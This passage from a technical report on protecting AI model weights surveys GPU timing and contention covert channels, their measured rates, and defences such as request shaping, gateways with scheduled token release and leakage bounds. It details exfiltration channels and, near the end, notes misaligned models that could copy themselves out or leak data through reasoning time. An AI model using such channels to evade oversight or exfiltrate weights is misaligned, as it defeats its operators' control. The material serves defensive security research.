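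Such a chip could read from an address that depends on a weight without leaking through timing, as long as every address in its memory takes the same time to read. A mixture-of-experts model would then leak less than it does on a GPU. But the compiler would have to reserve time for the most tokens an expert might receive, so the chip would be partly idle whenever an expert received fewer. Early exit and speculative decoding would also need a fixed number of steps, which would cancel much of the time they save.

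The theorem would have limits. Large models need many such chips, so the designers would have to include the links between them in the schedule. Any memory outside the chip could bring back variable delays. The clock would also have to run at a constant speed whatever the power draw.

A fixed schedule could also help an attacker who measures power or radio signals. Horvath and colleagues found that a GPU does not always execute the same calculation in the same clock cycle, which spreads the signal from a weight over several cycles, so they had to average neighbouring cycles. On a chip with a fixed schedule, each weight would enter the calculation at the same cycle every time, so the attacker would know when to look. Shielding or masking might therefore be more important on such a chip, even though its timing is easier to prove secure.

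## Contention for memory and interconnects between accelerators

A server usually has several accelerators, and a program on one may be able to detect what another is doing because they compete for the same hardware. Time protection does not cover this contention. An operating system can reset a cache when it switches between programs, but contention happens while both programs are running, so there is no switch at which to reset anything. A memory bus also holds no state from earlier use that could be reset.

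*DAGguise* (Deutsch, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows how much these delays can reveal. In its example, an attacker and a victim share a memory controller, the circuit that queues requests to the memory chips. The attacker reads from memory repeatedly, and each read takes *n* cycles while the victim is idle. If the victim reads from a different bank (a section of memory with its own queue), one of the attacker's reads takes slightly longer. If both use the same bank, that read takes about 2*n* cycles, and a little more if the victim's data are in a different row of the bank. The attacker can therefore work out how many requests the victim makes, when it makes them and roughly where its data are.

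### Two GPUs and one memory controller

Cloud providers often rent the GPUs in one server to different customers. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether using separate GPUs isolates the customers from each other. Their workstation had two Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada GPUs with no direct link between them. Each GPU accessed host memory through its own IOMMU, which translates device addresses into physical ones, but both shared a memory controller.

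An ordinary program on one GPU timed reads of its own data in host memory. The reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer when a second GPU wrote to a large area of host memory at 4 GB/s, but they did not slow down when the second GPU wrote repeatedly to a small area at the same rate. The delay grew with the number of different memory pages the second GPU touched and levelled off once those pages totalled around 24 MiB.

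Song and colleagues think that address translation causes the delay. An IOMMU remembers recent translations, but if a GPU touches too many pages, the IOMMU has to look up the rest in tables in host memory. Those lookups compete with the other GPU's reads. The researchers ran several tests to locate the cause:

- With the IOMMU switched off, the delay disappeared. It returned, at 70 nanoseconds, when they switched it back on.
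- On a second server, with two processors and separate memory controllers, a neighbour using the same controller added 336 nanoseconds to reads that normally took 845. A neighbour using the other controller added 0.3.
- Writes from the GPU to host memory caused the delay. Reads in the other direction changed it by at most three nanoseconds, however much memory they covered.

The second test is strong evidence that the two GPUs interfere at the memory controller, and it gave the same result with their roles reversed. The evidence about address translation is weaker because switching off the IOMMU may change other things about how data reach memory, and because the researchers could run that test only on the workstation.

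They then used the delays as a covert channel. On the two-processor server, a colluding program sent 512 random bits at 20 bits per second without error. In later tests, 1–2% of the bits were wrong at that speed, 0.5% at 50 bits per second and about 9% at 100. The sender's traffic limits the speed because it slows the receiver's measurements, so the receiver gets only about three per bit at the highest rate.

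### What the neighbour learned

Song and colleagues also tried to spy on language models without the victim's cooperation. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and kept part of their data in host memory. From the other GPU, the researchers estimated the length of each answer, and their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths.

That figure depends on favourable conditions. It comes from tests in which the length of each answer was fixed in advance, and the correlation fell to 0.71–0.80 when the model could stop by itself. The method also has to recognise where one request ends and the next begins, and it did so in six of nine runs with the three larger models. It needed gaps of about two seconds between requests and failed when the server handled two at once, as busy servers constantly do. Host memory also had to be under load, although an attacker could create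 that load.

Some models refuse requests briefly, so an answer's length can reveal a refusal. For one small model, refusals could be distinguished from answers with 95.5% balanced accuracy. The test revealed nothing for Mistral-7B, because it gave full-length answers to the prompts that were supposed to trigger refusals.

These are facts about the model's responses, not its weights. On the workstation, about 8 GB/s of weights flowed from host memory to the GPU, and about 1 GB/s of intermediate results flowed back. Only the traffic from the GPU to the host caused the delay, so the channel revealed little about the traffic that carried the weights. The leak still violates noninterference if the observer is another customer, because the policy releases the answer only to the person who asked for it, and other customers aren't entitled to learn even its length.

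A more typical production system showed no leak. Song and colleagues tested vLLM with LMCache, a program that moves a model's working data to host memory, in four configurations. Their detector scored between 0.495 and 0.497, where 0.5 is guessing. In a separate test with artificial traffic, they found no leak when the GPU wrote less than about 2 GB/s on average. The production system wrote in short bursts, which may have kept its average below that level. However, 2 GB/s is not an established safe limit, because it comes from one run on a machine whose normal read time kept drifting.

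### Faster channels on shared hardware

Programs that share more hardware can communicate much faster. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, studied the unit that handles almost every memory access by a GPU core. Two programs running on the same cores through Nvidia's Multi-Process Service, which lets several processes use a GPU at once, could exchange data at 20 Mbit/s on a V100 and 44 Mbit/s on the more recent H100.

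The programs do not have to share a core. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Network-on-Chip Microarchitecture-based Covert Channel in GPUs*, found that pairs of neighbouring cores on a V100 share a connection to the rest of the chip. If both cores write to memory heavily, each takes twice as long. A covert channel between one pair carried about 1 Mbit/s, and using many pairs in parallel raised the total to 24 Mbit/s.

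Other channels cross NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) showed that a program on one GPU can push data out of another's level 2 cache, because a GPU caches its own memory even when a different GPU is reading it. This channel relies on cache contents, but resetting the cache between turns would not help because both programs run at once. Channels that rely on competition for NVLink itself are slower. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) reports 70.6 kbit/s between two V100s in Google's cloud, and *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) reports 45.5 kbit/s between two GPUs of the same type.

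Nvidia also offers Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides one GPU into hardware partitions for different customers. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested MIG on the GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each part of host memory and moves busy pages into the GPU's own memory. All partitions share these counters, so a program in one partition can affect when another's pages move. A channel built on this effect carried 8.5 kbit/s with 1.5% of the bits wrong, or 15.5 kbit/s with about 5% wrong. A second channel, through the driver that the partitions share, carried 8.1 kbit/s.

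Processors have similar channels. In *Exploiting Parallel Memory Write Requests for Covert Channel Attacks*, Almusaddar and Naghibijouybari (2023) sent data between an Intel processor and the GPU on the same chip. Paccagnella, Gomez-Garcia and colleagues used the network that connects the cores of an Intel server processor as a channel.

| Shared hardware | Where the two programs ran | Best rate | Source |
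|---|---|---|---|
| Load/store unit | Same cores of an H100 | 44 Mbit/s | Han and Talbot |
| Level 2 cache | Two P100s connected by NVLink | 31.6 Mbit/s | Dutta and colleagues |
| Network inside a GPU | Neighbouring cores of a V100 | 24 Mbit/s | Ahn and colleagues |
| Network inside a processor | Different cores of an Intel server processor | 1.5 Mbit/s | Paccagnella and colleagues |
| NVLink | Two V100s | 70.6 kbit/s | Zhang and colleagues |
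| Page-migration counters | Two MIG partitions of a GH200 | 15.5 kbit/s | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
| Memory controller | Intel processor and its built-in GPU | 4.4 kbit/s | Almusaddar and Naghibijouybari |
| Memory controller | Two separate GPUs | 50 bit/s (100 bit/s with 9% errors) | Song and colleagues |

All of these rates require a colluding sender. Researchers learned much less from victims that did not cooperate. Dutta and colleagues worked out the number of neurons in one layer of a network. Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified which language model a neighbour was running and estimated the length of its prompts to within about five tokens on average. None of these attacks recovered a model's weights.

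Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider their finding a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink. They replied that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. Nvidia's first point is reasonable for a program that leaks by accident, but a program colluding with the attacker can encode any data in a coarse signal.

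### A channel without a clock

One possible defence is to give programs only a coarse clock, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Siddens, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *MEMORY DISORDER*, describe a channel that this would not stop. Modern processors may carry out memory operations in a different order from the one in the program. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 0, and two threads of the attacker's program run at the same time:

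```
thread 1:   x = 1         thread 2:   a = y
            y = 1                     b = x
```

If the second thread ends with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, it has read the later write but not the earlier one, so the hardware must have reordered the memory operations. How often this happens depends on how other programs are using the memory system, so the attacker can repeat the test many times and count the reorderings instead of measuring time.

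Siddens and colleagues detected other programs' activity in this way on all six processors they tried, including GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Apple. On an Apple M3 GPU, they built a covert channel that carried 16 bits per second with 95% accuracy, and they could tell which of several neural-network architectures another program was running. They estimate that a channel on an Intel processor could approach 30 kilobits per second. They did not build a full attack on the Nvidia or AMD GPU, and nobody yet knows exactly which components cause the reordering.

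This matters for proofs that exclude timing by giving the observer no clock, because the attacker reads only ordinary values from its own memory. The processor's memory model allows either result, and activity in another domain influences which one occurs. The random-number function that returned a secret had the same flaw, because its specification allowed any number. A proof could also miss this channel if it assumes memory operations happen in program order.

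### Separate controllers and constant footprints

Song and colleagues tested two defences against their attack. The first places customers who do not trust each other on different memory controllers. In their measurements, this reduced the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. The operator must know how the server is wired and keep each customer's data on the controllers assigned to that customer. The number of controllers also limits how many customers can share a server. The researchers did not measure the effect on performance or prove that the defence is secure.

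Song and colleagues' second defence makes the victim touch the same amount of host memory whatever it is doing. Without it, an attacker could distinguish a small footprint from a large one with 96% accuracy. When the victim padded its footprint to 64 MiB, an attacker who had retrained against the defence still reached 70%. At 256 MiB, accuracy fell to 47%, no better than guessing. But the amount of traffic also affects the delay, so a victim would have to keep that constant too. Song and colleagues have not measured how much this would slow a production server.

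### Fixed time slots

A memory controller can also prevent contention by never letting one domain's requests delay another's. Deutsch and colleagues describe an earlier design called Fixed Service, which works as follows:

1. The controller divides time into slots and assigns them to the domains in a fixed order.
2. Each request waits for its own domain's next slot.
3. If a domain has no request ready, its slot stays empty, even if other domains are waiting.

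The third rule provides the security. An ordinary controller would give the unused slot to another domain, which could then detect that the first was idle. The rule also wastes bandwidth, because with eight domains, one that needs a lot of memory traffic gets only an eighth of the total even if the other seven are idle. The proof that each enclave behaves like an air-gapped machine relies on fixed cycles of this kind.

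Ahn and colleagues simulated the same rule for the network inside a GPU, and it closed their channel. The rule could halve a core's memory bandwidth. Programs that used memory heavily lost up to 60% of their performance, while those that mostly calculated lost almost nothing. Generating tokens one at a time involves little arithmetic per weight, so it probably counts as heavy memory use.

### Traffic that follows a public pattern

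DAGguise, a design by Deutsch and colleagues, wastes less bandwidth. It puts a circuit called a request shaper between the victim's cache and the memory controller. The shaper sends requests in a pattern that does not depend on the secret, so the pattern can be public.

Suppose a program waits 100 cycles after each reply from memory before sending its next request if a secret bit is 0, and 200 cycles if the bit is 1. The public pattern says 150. The shaper then repeats three steps:

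1. It waits 150 cycles after the last reply.
2. If the program has a request waiting, the shaper sends it. When the bit is 0, every request is ready after 100 cycles and waits another 50.
3. If no request is waiting, the shaper sends a fake one. When the bit is 1, this happens regularly because the program is too slow.

In both cases, the controller receives a request 150 cycles after each reply. The pattern also fixes which bank each request goes to and whether it is a read or a write. Camouflage, an older design, reproduced only the right mixture of intervals, not their order, so an attacker could still distinguish a 200-cycle wait followed by a 400-cycle wait from the reverse.

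The shaper times each request from the last reply, so it slows down when other programs are using the memory. In the researchers' example, the time between the victim's requests grows from 250 cycles to 325, which leaves more bandwidth for the others. An attacker can cause this slowdown but learns nothing from it, because the delay depends only on the public pattern and the attacker's own requests.

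Deutsch and colleagues proved the following property, which is the two-run definition of noninterference with the exact time of every reply included in what the attacker sees:

```
for all victim requests v, v′ and all attacker requests a:
    replies to the attacker (v, a) = replies to the attacker (v′, a)
```

An automatic solver checked it in two stages. The solver first showed that an attacker cannot tell *v* from *v′* in the first six cycles after a reset. It then showed that, from any state, an attacker who has seen no difference for six cycles will see none in the seventh. Together these results cover runs of any length. The proof is for a very simple controller, which serves requests in order of arrival and takes two cycles for each, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the proof for a real controller.

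In simulations, DAGguise slowed a two-core system by 10% and an eight-core system with four protected programs by 34%. The two systems still ran 6% and 12% faster, respectively, than they did with fixed slots. The circuits for eight domains would occupy 0.037 square millimetres. DAGguise does not hide when a program finishes, so the delay before an answer would need separate protection.

Nobody has reported results for DAGguise on an accelerator, but it should suit dense transformers fairly well. They read their weights in a fixed order, so the public pattern could follow the model's normal traffic closely and need few fake requests. A mixture-of-experts model would need more fake requests, because its choice of experts changes which banks it reads.

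### Sharing nothing

The simplest defence is to rent a whole server. For a model as large as Kimi K3, this costs little extra because the model fills eight GPUs anyway. For a model that fits on one GPU, renting the whole server could mean paying for seven idle ones.

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes an Nvidia B300 server in which each confidential-computing customer receives one, two, four or eight GPUs and a private partition of the switches that connect them. Software outside the customer's control sets up the partition before the customer's system starts. All eight GPUs still use the same two switches, so someone has to show that traffic in one partition cannot delay traffic in another.

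Earlier systems suggest that isolation between customers needs checking. MIG was meant to provide it, but its partitions shared the page-migration counters. In Google's cloud, Zhang and colleagues found a leak between virtual machines that had separate GPUs. The attacker could not cause delays, but an older driver let the attacker read counters of NVLink traffic and work out what kind of image the other customer was rendering. A rule against sharing therefore has to cover counters and drivers as well as memory and cores.

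### How long a terabyte takes

One terabyte of weights contains 8 × 10^12 bits. The time needed to send them between separate GPUs at 20 bits per second, and the speed needed to send them in a month, are:

```
8 × 10^12 bits / 20 bit/s    =  4 × 10^11 seconds  ≈  12,700 years
8 × 10^12 bits / 30 days     ≈  3.1 Mbit/s
```

A sender could do somewhat better by going faster and correcting the errors. At 100 bits per second with 9% of bits wrong at random, an error-correcting code could deliver at most about 56 bits per second, so sending the weights would still take about 4,500 years.

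The next table applies the same arithmetic to other rates and to smaller secrets. The 100-megabyte file represents the extra weights a company might train to adapt an open model. The times exclude delays from errors and interruptions.

| Rate | 1 terabyte of weights | 100 megabytes of weights | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bit/s | 12,700 years | 1.3 years | 13 seconds |
| 15.5 kbit/s | 16 years | 14 hours | 0.02 seconds |
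| 70.6 kbit/s | 3.6 years | 3 hours | 0.004 seconds |
| 24 Mbit/s | 4 days | 33 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |
| 44 Mbit/s | 2 days | 18 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |

Every channel in the earlier comparison that exceeds 3.1 Mbit/s, or about a terabyte a month, requires the receiver to run on the same GPU or to reach its cache over NVLink. An operator who keeps other customers off both therefore closes all of these channels. This is useful evidence but not a guarantee, because the rates are only the best that researchers have achieved so far, and the load/store channel more than doubled in speed between the V100 and the H100.

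Even the slowest of these channels, however, could take only seconds to leak a secret as small as the key to an encrypted copy of the weights. The attacker does not always need a colluding program. Han and Talbot recovered a complete 128-bit AES key from a GPU by timing the encryption itself.

Limiting a channel's speed is therefore a sensible way to protect a terabyte of weights but a poor way to protect their key. A leak of one bit every 34 hours would reveal a 256-bit key within a year, and no test of a server could plausibly rule out a channel that slow. Keeping the key on a separate device that decrypts the weights would be safer, because no program on the shared server would ever hold the key.

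## Writing timing into a specification for model weights

A confidentiality specification for model weights has to define what outsiders may learn and what they can observe. They may learn the model's answers, so the specification compares sets of weights that give the same answers:

```
for all weights w, w′ of the same shape, and all queries q:
    if    model(w, q) = model(w′, q)
    then  obs(server(w, q)) = obs(server(w′, q))
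```

Here *q* is a list of queries with their arrival times, *model* is the mathematical function the server is supposed to calculate, and *server* is everything that happens when the actual machine handles the queries. As before, *obs* picks out what the outsider sees. Weights "of the same shape" belong to the same architecture, which the policy treats as public. If the model samples tokens randomly, *q* also includes the random numbers, so both runs use the same ones.

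The property also covers an attacker who chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers and delays, because an attacker who has seen no difference between the two runs so far sends the same next query in both.

The condition refers to *model*, not to the text that the server actually sends. Suppose a hostile program on the server writes "large" instead of "big" whenever a certain weight is positive. If the condition compared the texts sent, it would exclude any two sets of weights that led to different wording, and the program would pass. Because the condition uses *model*, the comparison includes them and the proof fails, as it did for the program that overwrote every salary before publishing the average.

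The specification must then define *model* exactly, including the order in which the server adds numbers. Floating-point sums vary slightly with that order, and the difference can occasionally change which token scores highest. If the specification left the order open, a hostile program could choose it based on a secret.

This version of the property applies to a customer who receives the answers. Another cloud tenant receives none, so it must see the same thing for any two sets of weights, even if their answers differ.

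The strength of the property depends on *obs*, and the following sections consider four choices. As an example, suppose *w* and *w′* both answer a query with "Paris". In *w′*, experts 3 and 7 have swapped places in memory. Its numbers also make the GPU use slightly more power, so the answer takes 415 milliseconds instead of 412. (These times are invented.)

### Observing only the answers

The simplest specification includes only the contents and order of the messages that leave the server:

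```
obs = messages
```

The example passes because both messages contain "Paris". A team like seL4's could prove part of this theorem by showing that data leaves the weights' domain only through the permitted route. The developers of the inference software would have to prove the rest by showing that the messages contain only what *model* prescribes. The hardware must also calculate correctly, and devices must access only the memory assigned to them.

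The specification lists timing as an assumption, such as "outsiders cannot use response times, shared hardware or power to distinguish two sets of weights that give the same answers". Measurements by the operator or an independent laboratory could support this assumption but never fully establish it. *The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) reports 2,000 hours of observations of timing channels on seL4. In its best result, a defence appeared to reduce a channel to zero, but the data could not rule out a leak of 0.1 bits per second, which would reveal a 256-bit key in 43 minutes.

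Under the theorem, a hostile program in the weights' domain cannot write weights into a message, but it may still be able to signal through delays.

### Adding a leakage trace

The observer can also receive the leakage trace that constant-time verification uses:

```
obs = messages + branches, memory addresses and operands of variable-time instructions
```

The example now fails because the two runs read expert weights from different addresses. It could pass only if the policy also released the choice of experts.

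If the software satisfies this property and the chip satisfies the matching leakage contract, an attacker who measures the hardware sees no difference either. Reineke states this composition result for starting states that "differ only in private data". The proof doesn't depend on why two states count as equivalent, so it also holds for states with different weights that give the same answers.

The model's developers could prove the software part. The hardware part is harder. Reineke thinks commercial processors are probably too complex for even their own designers to verify with current algorithms. Some tools instead derive the contract from the processor's design. One of them, VeloCT, can handle the out-of-order processor BOOM, but it never classifies branches or memory accesses as safe, even when they use only public data. An inference program needs both, so it could not run under such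 a contract.

One contract is weaker than another if it allows more leakage, and a chip that satisfies a contract also satisfies every weaker one. A specification could therefore name the weakest contract under which the inference software is secure, and the operator could buy any chip that satisfies it.

As with any constant-time proof, this approach covers a hostile program only if the developers include that program in the proof.

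### Adding a clock and partitioned hardware

Time protection uses an observer for a neighbour who takes turns with the weights' domain on the same processor:

```
obs = the neighbour's own messages
      + the clock and the core's state during the neighbour's turns
      + the neighbour's part of the outer caches
```

The example passes for this neighbour, just as the earlier example with domains W and S did.

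Operating-system developers could prove the software part, and they can use the touched-address theorem to do so without knowing the exact order of memory accesses. The manufacturer has to provide the guarantees that Buckley and colleagues list, chiefly that software can reset or partition all the relevant hardware state. Their approach is still limited to a single core.

Unlike the constant-time approach, this one covers a hostile program in the weights' domain, but only if the neighbour is the one receiving its signals. It doesn't hide timing differences from a customer on the network, who still receives "Paris" after 412 milliseconds in one run and 415 in the other.

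### Observing every cycle

The most detailed of these observers sees the chip's external signals:

```
obs = every signal on the chip's external connections, in every clock cycle
```

The air-gap theorem of Lau and colleagues provides the guarantee the specification needs for a neighbour on another core, because the neighbour's imaginary machine contains no weights. The theorem covers hostile programs, including ones that compete for memory while the neighbour is running. It assumes hardware with fixed shares of memory access and a complete flush between enclaves. Only the manufacturer could prove that a closed accelerator meets this assumption.

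Lau and colleagues explicitly exclude remote timing attacks. To extend their theorem to customers, the manufacturer and the model's developers would have to prove that the answer leaves in the same cycle for both sets of weights. Even that proof would not make the example safe, because a change in the GPU's clock speed could make the same number of cycles take 412 milliseconds in one run and 415 in the other.

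### A dedicated server behind a gateway

Suppose a company runs its model on an eight-GPU server that it shares with nobody. The server connects only to a gateway, a small separate computer with verified software. The gateway passes customers' queries to the server and returns the answers. The inference software includes a hostile component that can read all the weights.

Because no outsider runs programs on the server, nobody has to prove that its caches, memory controllers or links between GPUs keep outsiders apart. The operator does not need to divide the cache by colour, reset cores between turns or reserve slots for memory requests, so the model can run at the hardware's full speed. Caches and contention still affect how long an answer takes, but an outsider can detect this only through the gateway.

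Exclusive use of the GPUs is not enough to support this argument. Jain and colleagues describe attackers who reach a server over a shared management network, or from a GPU on the same high-speed fabric. They also cite an attack in which another host used idle time on the PCIe connection to copy GPU memory. The operator therefore needs a list of every connection to the server, including those that only administrators use. An auditor can check this list without knowing how a GPU works internally.

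The remaining obligations concern what passes through the gateway.

The gateway can't easily tell whether an answer is the one that *model* prescribes. If the hostile component can choose between two equally good tokens at every step, it can hide one bit in each token. At 40 tokens per second, leaking a 256-bit key would take 6.4 seconds. Running the same query on a second server with independently written software and comparing the answers could detect this, but it would double the hardware and require both servers to round numbers identically.

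An easier measure is to limit how much data leaves the server. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions gateways with rate limits for high-security data centres. Suppose the gateway releases at most 10,000 tokens per second across all customers, from a vocabulary of 131,072. Each token carries at most 17 bits, so at most 170,000 bits leave per second, and a terabyte of weights would take about 18 months to leak. The actual time would be much longer, because a sender who used all 17 bits would produce gibberish. The limit would not protect a key, so the key still has to stay off the server.

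Messages can also leak information through their size and number. The gateway can put every token in a packet of the same size, but someone tapping the network could still count the packets. The policy must either allow that person to learn the length of each answer or require the gateway to pad every answer to the maximum length.

The gateway's own timing can also carry a hidden signal. If each token from the server interrupts the gateway, the hostile component can choose when to send a token and so delay a packet to a customer by a few microseconds. Sison and colleagues recognise this problem in their browser example, where a trusted encryption program stands between the browser and the network. They note that proving such a program does not pass on a hidden signal takes sophisticated reasoning, such as a proof that it is constant-time. The gateway can make this proof easier by ignoring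 interrupts from the server and reading a fixed-size block at fixed times, whether or not the block contains a token.

NIST's draft describes an "AI gateway" that also routes work, balances load, counts tokens and filters content. All of that would be very hard to verify. An operator could keep those functions on the server's side and make the verified gateway a separate, much smaller device that only controls when and how much data leaves. This device could use an open processor design for which researchers have proved some timing properties.

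### Releasing tokens on a schedule

To hide the server's timing, the gateway can hold each token until a time fixed in advance:

```
release time of token k = A + D + (k − 1) × T
```

*A* is when the query arrived, *D* is the delay before the first token and *T* is the interval between tokens. If every token is ready by its release time, the release times don't depend on the weights. Two sets of weights that give the same answers then produce the same messages at the same times, so the property holds for a customer who can time the messages.

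The accelerator only has to meet an upper limit on its time per token. That limit alone cannot establish noninterference, but the gateway removes the remaining timing differences by delaying any output that is early. The GPU's manufacturer therefore doesn't have to promise that timing is independent of the data. The delay would hide a difference of a few per cent, like the one Tao and colleagues measured.

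Suppose the first token is ready after 300 milliseconds and each later token takes 20. The gateway uses *D* = 400 and *T* = 25. The table shows the times in milliseconds.

| Token | Ready | Released | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100 |
| 2 | 320 | 425 | 105 |
| 101 | 2,300 | 2,900 | 600 |
| 500 | 10,280 | 12,875 | 2,595 |

A 500-token answer takes about 12.9 seconds instead of 10.3, or 25% longer. The time to spare grows with every token, so a brief stall matters mainly near the start. *D* can be larger for longer prompts, because the customer already knows the prompt's length. The time limits must hold at the highest load the gateway admits.

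Cock and colleagues tested scheduled release on seL4. Their attacker sent one of two encrypted packets to a server that used the OpenSSL encryption library, then tried to tell from a single response time which packet the server had processed. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Server | Attacker's location | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version | Next to the server | 100% |
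| Vulnerable version | 12,000 km away | 63% |
| OpenSSL's constant-time repair | Next to the server | 62% |
| Vulnerable version with scheduled release | Next to the server | 57% |

Scheduled release leaked less than the constant-time repair and added less delay, about 10 microseconds per response compared with 60. The test between Oregon and Sydney shows that distance is a poor defence, because random network delays hide only part of the signal. Deliberately adding random delays has the same weakness. Cock and colleagues calculate that reducing a channel more than tenfold this way takes an enormous amount of noise.

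They could not explain the difference that remained with scheduled release. Even with a success rate of only 57%, an attacker who could repeat the measurement about 270 times and take a majority vote would be right 99% of the time, if the errors were independent. Verifying a gateway would include finding the causes of such differences.

The experiment also showed that using the waiting time for other work can leak information. With one thread, the server began to lose packets at 1,400 per second, compared with 3,000 for the vulnerable version. A second thread recovered most of the capacity, but throughput then depended on how quickly the server had processed each packet, so the leak moved from delay to throughput. A gateway for a model server must therefore also admit new queries at a rate that does not depend on how fast the server finishes old ones.

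Hidden reasoning makes a fixed schedule much slower. If a model can reason for up to 320 seconds before it answers, *D* would have to be 320 seconds for every query. The gateway could instead start the answer at the next of six fixed times: 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 seconds after the query. The start time then reveals at most log2 6 ≈ 2.6 bits per query. An answer that takes more than ten seconds to prepare would start within twice its preparation time. However, a hostile component could use the six start times to send a 256-bit key in about 100 queries.

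### When a token misses its deadline

Nobody has proved an upper limit on the time a large GPU server takes to produce a token, so an operator would have to set the schedule from measurements. Faults or congestion would sometimes make a token late, and the gateway cannot hide the delay from the customer because it has nothing to send.

If the gateway leaves the slot empty and continues, a hostile component can miss deadlines on purpose and leak up to one bit per slot. With a slot every 25 milliseconds, this is up to 40 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in 6.4 seconds. Ending the answer at the first missed deadline would leak less, but it would still reveal which of 500 tokens was late, or that none was, which is about nine bits per query.

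Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, offer a more systematic solution. They put a program called a mitigator around the source of the events, and it delays them so that their timing contains only a limited amount of information. A designer can choose any limit, but lower limits make the system slower. In predictive mitigation, the schedule is a prediction of when tokens will be ready, and the mitigator changes it only when the prediction fails. A simple version for the gateway would work as follows:

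1. The gateway starts with an interval of 25 milliseconds and releases tokens on schedule.
2. If a token misses its deadline, the gateway doubles the interval and keeps the slower schedule from then on.
3. After six missed deadlines, the interval is 1.6 seconds. A seventh stops the service until an operator has investigated.

The customer can calculate every release time from the list of slots in which a deadline passed. If the stream has at most *K* slots and at most *m* missed deadlines, each of the *m* either occurs in one of the *K* slots or never occurs. The timing can therefore take at most (*K* + 1)^*m* different forms:

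```
leak ≤ m × log2(K + 1) bits
```

A day-long stream has at most 3,456,000 slots. With seven missed deadlines, the limit is about 152 bits for the day. If the gateway only left slots empty, the limit would be about 3.5 million bits.

The limit applies even if a hostile component controls when every token is ready, but only until someone resets the schedule. If the operator resets it to 25 milliseconds every morning, the component can leak a 256-bit key in two days. Giving each customer a separate schedule also weakens the limit, because an attacker with 1,000 accounts can leak up to 1,000 times as much. A single schedule for everyone avoids this, but one customer could slow the whole service by sending queries that take unusually long. Guo and Tomlinson list such queries as a denial-of-service threat.

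A specification that allows some leakage needs a weaker property than noninterference. For a limit of *B* bits, it could be:

```
for all queries q, and any collection of weights that give the same answers to q:
    number of different observations ≤ 2^B
```

If *B* is zero, there can be only one observation, which is the original property.

### What weight-security standards cover

NIST's draft lists side-channel attacks, contention between tenants and malicious use of power or heat among the threats to shared AI data centres. NIST intends to base later guidelines on this analysis.

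ETSI, a European standards organisation, has gone further by publishing requirements in a specification, TS 104 033, released in June, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026). The specification includes isolation of accelerator resources so that tenants can't access each other's workloads, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. A system could fit this description and still leak through timing, because a tenant can measure delays without accessing another tenant's workload.

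The most specific measures are for emissions. In 2024, the RAND Corporation introduced the term Security Level 5 (SL5) for protection that could plausibly stop the world's most capable state attackers, and a separate organisation is now developing a standard for it. *Security architecture*, part of that standard, calls for radio shielding and power conditioning in secure areas. Systems that hold the weights must also be in shielded racks that meet a US National Security Agency specification. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also lists leaked emanations among the attacks that defenders must consider.

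*Open questions*, another part of the standard, lists as undecided how much the racks must weaken signals, whether the weights need their own rack, room or building, and how to isolate power and cooling systems that several secure areas share. The last question matters even if the shielding works perfectly, because a hostile program might send signals through these shared systems by varying how much power it draws.

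The standard's *Threat model* includes side-channel attacks and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the data centre. The current revision has no measures specifically for misaligned models, although many of its defences against state attackers would also help. A misaligned model that could choose how long to reason before answering could create a timing channel without hostile software. A release schedule would limit that channel, but shielding would not affect it.

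### One theorem or separate arguments

The main reason to want one theorem for the whole system is that leaks can arise from interactions between parts that were analysed separately. Cock and colleagues found an example on an Arm processor with a coloured cache. The remaining channel carried only five bits per second when they measured how many cache lines the receiver could read, but 2,900 bits per second when they counted the processor cycles the receiver's program used. A difference of perhaps one cycle decided whether the program read a shared counter before or after an update. The program then either stopped immediately or ran for another full millisecond, which made the difference easy to measure. Someone who had studied the cache and the scheduler separately could have missed this leak.

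Part of such a theorem already exists for programs. *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2012) presents a programming language whose type checker guarantees a limit on how much a program leaks through its external timing. The paper states its assumptions about the hardware formally, so that designers can build hardware that satisfies them.

One reason to keep the arguments separate is that their evidence comes in different forms. A proof assistant can check a gateway's code, but not whether the door of a shielded rack fits properly. Hardware also changes faster than proofs. Cock and colleagues tested a defence that switches between programs after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time. It worked almost perfectly on a chip from 2005 but very badly on one from 2012. An operator who replaces the GPUs every few years needs to be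 able to replace the evidence about them without repeating everything else.

The better choice is a single theorem with explicit premises and separate evidence for each premise. Everyone then has to use the same observer, and the theorem shows whether the premises are sufficient together. "This channel is too noisy to be useful" is a dangerous premise, because another component may remove the noise, as the scheduler did. A limit on the number of different outcomes is safer because, as Cock and colleagues point out, it still applies after the noise has gone. The limit for predictive mitigation is of this kind.

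The table shows which kind of evidence would support each part of the specification. A "contract" is a guarantee about the hardware that the manufacturer could prove or others could test. "Physical argument" includes inspections of wiring and measurements of the site. A contract might eventually cover some emissions, since Reineke cites a proof that the small processor Ibex satisfies a contract for power use.

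| Channel | Server shared with outsiders | Dedicated server behind a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Theorem about the gateway, plus a contract that limits the time per token | The same |
| Caches | Theorem about the operating system, plus a contract for resetting and partitioning | Physical argument that no outsider has a connection to the server |
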